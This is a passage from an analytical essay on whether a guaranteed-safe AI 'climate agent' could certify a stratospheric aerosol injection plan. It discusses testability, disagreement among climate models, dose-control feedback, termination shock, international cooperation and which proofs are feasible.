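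Monitoring a trial can lead to a correction only if the harm appears early, somebody is measuring it, and there is still time to undo it. Counting jobs among the French graduates who received help would not have revealed the losses of those who didn't. Officials could use the cameras at Stockholm's 18 charging points to tell within weeks whether traffic had fallen, but they also had to track what kind of cars people were buying, which took several years.

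## Could a world model certify a plan to cool the climate?

A programme to cool the whole planet would be much harder to try out or stop than Stockholm's congestion charge, which the city could switch off without lasting changes to its streets. Planning such a programme is the most ambitious use that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for guaranteed-safe AI. They imagine a "climate agent", an AI that designs geoengineering plans (deliberate changes to the climate) and has them verified before anyone carries them out.

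They describe it in a few lines. The problem is that greenhouse gases are destabilising the climate and threatening ecosystems. The specification is to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy. The world model covers "complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes". They don't define "stable" or "healthy", or choose an intervention. They also don't mention governments, which would have to carry out the plan for decades.

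### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Scientists have studied stratospheric aerosol injection more than any other intervention. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it would turn into tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight into space. Winds would spread the droplets around the world, and most would fall out within a year or two. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, released about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991, and the planet was about 0.5°C cooler the next year.

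The droplets would leave the greenhouse gases where they are, so the cooling would last only as long as the flights continued.

### The dispute over trials

Greentech Media's *Geoengineering* reported that the climate scientist Alan Robock, the philosopher Martin Bunzl and two colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody can test geoengineering without using it at full scale. One reason is that new sulphur tends to make existing droplets grow, and larger droplets cool the planet less. To measure this effect, researchers would have to keep injecting sulphur into an established cloud of droplets, and they can't confine such a cloud to one place.

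The other reason is that normal weather variation would hide the effects of a small test. Two eruptions, in 2008 and 2009, each released 1.5 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide with no measurable effect on the climate. Robock and his co-authors thought that 5 million tonnes a year would have a visible effect, but that it might also reduce the summer rains that more than two billion people in Africa and Asia depend on. Bunzl contrasts this with medicine, where researchers can try a vaccine on one person without endangering everyone else. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes him as saying that nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere".

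MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a weaker test could still be informative. They proposed switching the cooling on and off every few years and looking for changes in the climate that follow the same rhythm. The typical error in the estimated response, as a fraction of the response itself, is then

$$\frac{1}{s\,u\,\sqrt{N}},$$

where $u$ is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, $N$ is its length in years, and $s$ is how strongly a quantity responds compared with its natural variation. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take 3.7 watts per square metre. In their simulations $s$ was 0.83 for global temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall over India. A test at 1 watt would therefore need about 23 years to estimate the temperature response with an error of 25%. To estimate the Indian rainfall response equally well would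 take about 220 years, and halving the strength of the test would quadruple both times.

A shorter test could still rule out some extreme temperature responses. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that a ten-year test at 0.4 watts would show, with 90% confidence, that the response at full strength was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate.

MacMynowski and colleagues' reply succeeds for global temperature, but their own figures support Robock on regional rainfall. On most of the planet, a 1-watt test would take more than 50 years to reveal even a local change in temperature. Switching the cooling on and off also distorts the result because land cools faster than the sea. For a given change in global temperature, Indian rainfall could change up to seven times as much in a two-year cycle as under steady cooling. They also simulated a dimmer sun instead of droplets, so their results don't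 address droplet growth. A test that weakens sunlight for everyone for a decade is not small, and they concede that one could accurately call it "sub-scale deployment".

### Outdoor experiments and private companies

Much smaller experiments could show how particles form and spread in the first hours after an aircraft releases them, but even these have been hard to carry out. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that opponents, including the Indigenous Saami people, helped stop a test called SCoPEx in Sweden in 2021, and that officials in Alameda, California, shut down a sea-salt spraying experiment in 2024 after residents complained that nobody had consulted them.

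Private companies have been less hesitant. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sends up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" (Green Prophet, *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun*, 2026). Its larger rival Stardust has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). Stardust planned to start outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity imposes a de facto moratorium on large-scale use but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial tests (IO+, *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). International rules therefore leave room for small tests of the particles, but not for tests large enough to reveal a change in the climate.

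Stardust is developing its own particles to replace sulphur. This makes certification harder in one respect, because volcanoes have given scientists some evidence about sulphur but none about a new material. Critics also complain that the company has not disclosed what its particles contain. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026), co-written by a Stardust founder, argues that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools needed for any decision. Better instruments would make it easier to track a cloud of particles, but they wouldn't make the monsoon less variable.

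### Where climate models agree

Since experiments can't settle what will happen to regional rainfall, a climate agent would have to rely on its world model. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) compares four climate models' simulations of the same programme. The programme begins in 2035 and injects equal amounts of sulphur dioxide at 30° north and 30° south, aiming to hold global temperature at about 1.5°C above its preindustrial level. The table gives averages for 2065–2084. Its last column shows how tropical rainfall changes in each model under global warming without injection.

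| Model | Cooling achieved | Sulphur dioxide per year | Cooling per million tonnes a year | Tropical rain under warming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESM | 1.28°C | 11.7 million tonnes | 0.11°C | Shifts south |
| E3SM | 1.49°C | 15.0 million tonnes | 0.10°C | Shifts north |
| MIROC | 1.07°C | 8.9 million tonnes | 0.12°C | Gathers at the equator |
| UKESM | 1.88°C | 14.5 million tonnes | 0.13°C | Increases, with no similar decrease nearby |

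The average dose, 12.5 million tonnes, is equivalent to a Pinatubo eruption every 19 months. The dose varies between models mainly because they predict different amounts of warming. Their estimates of how much each tonne cools the planet are close, but Lee and colleagues warn that this agreement "may not imply accuracy".

The cooling per tonne is the haze that a tonne produces multiplied by the cooling per unit of haze. CESM and UKESM produce more haze per tonne than the other two models, but less cooling per unit of haze. Suppose, in made-up units, that one model multiplies 2 by 3 and another multiplies 3 by 2. Both get 6, but the true answer could be 9 if the higher figures are right, or 4 if the lower ones are. All four models also represent the droplets in similar ways, and modellers have tested them against Pinatubo, which was a single eruption rather than decades of continuous injection.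 The research organisation Reflective adds in its *Supplementary methods* that the true uncertainty is probably sometimes wider than the range of the models, because they all leave out certain processes, such as small-scale turbulence. Comparing the models with each other could not reveal this kind of structural error.

Regional effects are even less certain. In all four models, injection roughly cancels the extra rain that warming brings to the middle and high latitudes. In the tropics, it reverses some changes, worsens others and adds new ones. Dong, Hurrell and Barnes (2026), in *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, found that injection could nearly halve the projected increase in the year's heaviest rainfall, averaged across the mainland United States. But in the Mid-Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest, it only slightly reduced the increase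 in how often extreme rain falls.

Even the best place to inject aerosols depends on the model. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* reports that injections work best at lower latitudes in CESM and at high latitudes in UKESM, so a climate agent that searched only one model could choose a plan that does badly in the other. Injecting at 15° and 60° in both hemispheres worked reasonably well in both models.

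### Holding the average steady

A guarantee about global temperature doesn't require anyone to know the exact cooling per tonne, because operators can correct the dose every year. Simulated programmes already do this. Let $e_t$ be the number of degrees by which the planet exceeds its target in year $t$, and suppose that operators raise the annual dose by $g$ million tonnes for each degree of excess. If each million tonnes cools the planet by $k$ degrees, and greenhouse gases add $w$ degrees a year, then

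$$e_{t+1} = (1-gk)\,e_t + w.$$

Researchers commonly estimate that one degree of cooling takes 8 to 16 million tonnes a year, which puts $k$ between 1/16 and 1/8. With $g=8$, $gk$ is between 1/2 and 1, so each year's correction removes at least half of the excess. If warming continues at the models' average of $w=0.03$°C a year, the excess settles at $w/(gk)$, or at most 0.06°C. A verifier could prove this for every $k$ in the range.

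The approach would still be sound in the real world, but operators would have to adjust the dose more gently and accept a looser limit, because the climate varies from year to year and the oceans respond slowly.

Operators who adjust only the total dose can control only one measure of temperature. Injecting at several latitudes lets them also manage the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles, as Visioni, Robock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) contribution to CMIP7*. But healthy ecosystems depend on many other things, including ozone. In all five models in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), the global amount of ozone falls during the first three decades. Visioni and colleagues also note that climate models may lack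 key ecological processes, and a verifier can't use a model that doesn't simulate tree death to check whether a forest would stay healthy.

### If the flights stop

In the four models, injected sulphur stays in the atmosphere for 8 to 17 months on average. If flights stop for $t$ months and the average stay is $\tau$ months, the share of particles remaining is roughly

$$e^{-t/\tau}.$$

After three months, 69% to 84% would remain, but after two years only 5% to 24% would. A short interruption would therefore do little harm. Partly for this reason, a study described in climatechange.ie's *Solar geoengineering* argues that people exaggerate the danger of a sudden stop.

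A long interruption would be much worse. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the injections offset an average of 1.43°C of warming over 2065–2084. If one degree of that returned within ten years, on top of the usual 0.3°C, the planet would warm more than four times as fast as without the programme. SRM360's *What is termination shock* cites a study in which species would have to migrate almost three times faster, on average, than under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat. GeoMIP, which coordinates these model comparisons, has added a sudden stop at the end of 2084 to its new round of experiments.

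This danger undermines one of the framework's main safeguards, the backup system that takes over if the world model proves wrong. The backup would have to keep injecting, perhaps for a very long time. Phasing out 1.43°C of cooling without adding more than 0.1°C a decade to global warming would take governments about 140 years.

### Decades of cooperation

According to an article in National Review, Robock has warned that without emissions cuts the injections would have to continue for hundreds of years, and that society might lose the interest or the means. If the chance of a lasting stop were 1% a year, the programme would have a 61% chance of surviving for 50 years and a 13% chance of surviving for 200. A verifier can do that calculation, but the 1% is a guess about wars, elections and budgets. If the world model is instead nondeterministic and allows governments to do anything, they may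 stop the injections, so it can't be proved that the climate will stay stable. Several countries could keep spare aircraft in case one withdrew, though this would help less if they went to war with each other.

Governments might also cut emissions less once they had another way to limit warming. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says people have typically seen geoengineering as a way to deter such cuts. Suppose warming sped up from 0.3°C to 0.4°C a decade as a result. After 50 years the programme would have to offset 2°C instead of 1.5°C, which would mean injecting about 18 million tonnes a year instead of 14 million. A sudden stop would then be more dangerous. But the prospect of injection might also alarm voters into supporting deeper cuts. No such programme has ever run, so there is no record of how people behave when one is working.

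A government might also ignore the certified plan and start its own. Reflective's *v1.0 Emulator Explainer* (2025) warns that injecting in only one hemisphere could drastically change rainfall around the world, endanger the food supplies of billions of people and lead to international conflict. Visioni and colleagues describe a lower-altitude method that might need only modified existing aircraft. More countries could presumably attempt it, though it would take 56% to 76% more sulphur for the same cooling.

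Droughts would cause disputes even if everybody followed the plan. Suppose a region has a 10% chance of a severe drought in any year. It then has a 65% chance of at least one in the programme's first decade, even if the injections have no effect on its weather. Its government could blame the programme, and nobody could show what would have happened without it. For the same reason, the operators could deny responsibility for a drought they had caused.

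Even identifying which plan the operators were following would take years of climate observations. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a program to distinguish five injection strategies with the same global temperature target. The program could tell them apart reliably only 8 to 14 years after the injections began, and no single measurement from one region was as informative as the global and regional data together. It was also trained and tested on simulations from the same climate model, so distinguishing the strategies in the real climate would probably be harder. Inspectors could identify the plan sooner by watching the aircraft, but that would not tell them who caused a drought.

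### Which guarantees are within reach

| Guarantee | What a proof could cover | What it would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The control software never orders more than a set dose or favours one hemisphere | Every possible input | The equipment obeys and nobody tampers with it |
| Global temperature stays near its target | Every cooling rate in a stated range | The true rate is in that range and the flights continue |
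| A brief halt causes little warming | Every particle lifetime in a stated range | Somebody restarts the flights within months |
| Rainfall in a given region stays within limits | The climate models on a list | At least one of them is right about that region |
| Ecosystems stay healthy | A few measures, such as temperature | Those measures capture what living things need |
| Governments keep cooperating and cutting emissions | Nothing useful | The whole claim |

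Engineers could probably provide the guarantee about software with existing methods. The guarantees about global temperature and brief halts are plausible as conditional promises, and would be useful because governments could learn from them how large an error in the science the programme could tolerate. The other guarantees are not feasible, including the guarantee of a healthy ecosystem, which the climate agent's specification most clearly requires.

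Dalrymple and colleagues hope proofs will help rivals cooperate, because each side can check a certificate without trusting the other. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries have ratified partly because they could verify one another's compliance. Inspectors could check the control software and count the flights. But governments would have to agree on a climate model before they could use a certificate about rainfall, and a government whose farmers lose rain in one model would have reason to insist on another. Governments would also have to agree on a target temperature, which is a dispute over standards that can't be settled by modelling.

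Governments would not get a guarantee by refusing to inject either. The four models disagree about how tropical rainfall will shift under warming alone, so a verifier that rejected every injection plan over regional rainfall would also have to reject continued warming. Governments would have to compare two uncertain futures, and the evidence for comparing them is still poor. Dakota Gruener of Reflective writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly or should rule it out. Reflective's plan for finding out lists 45 research activities.
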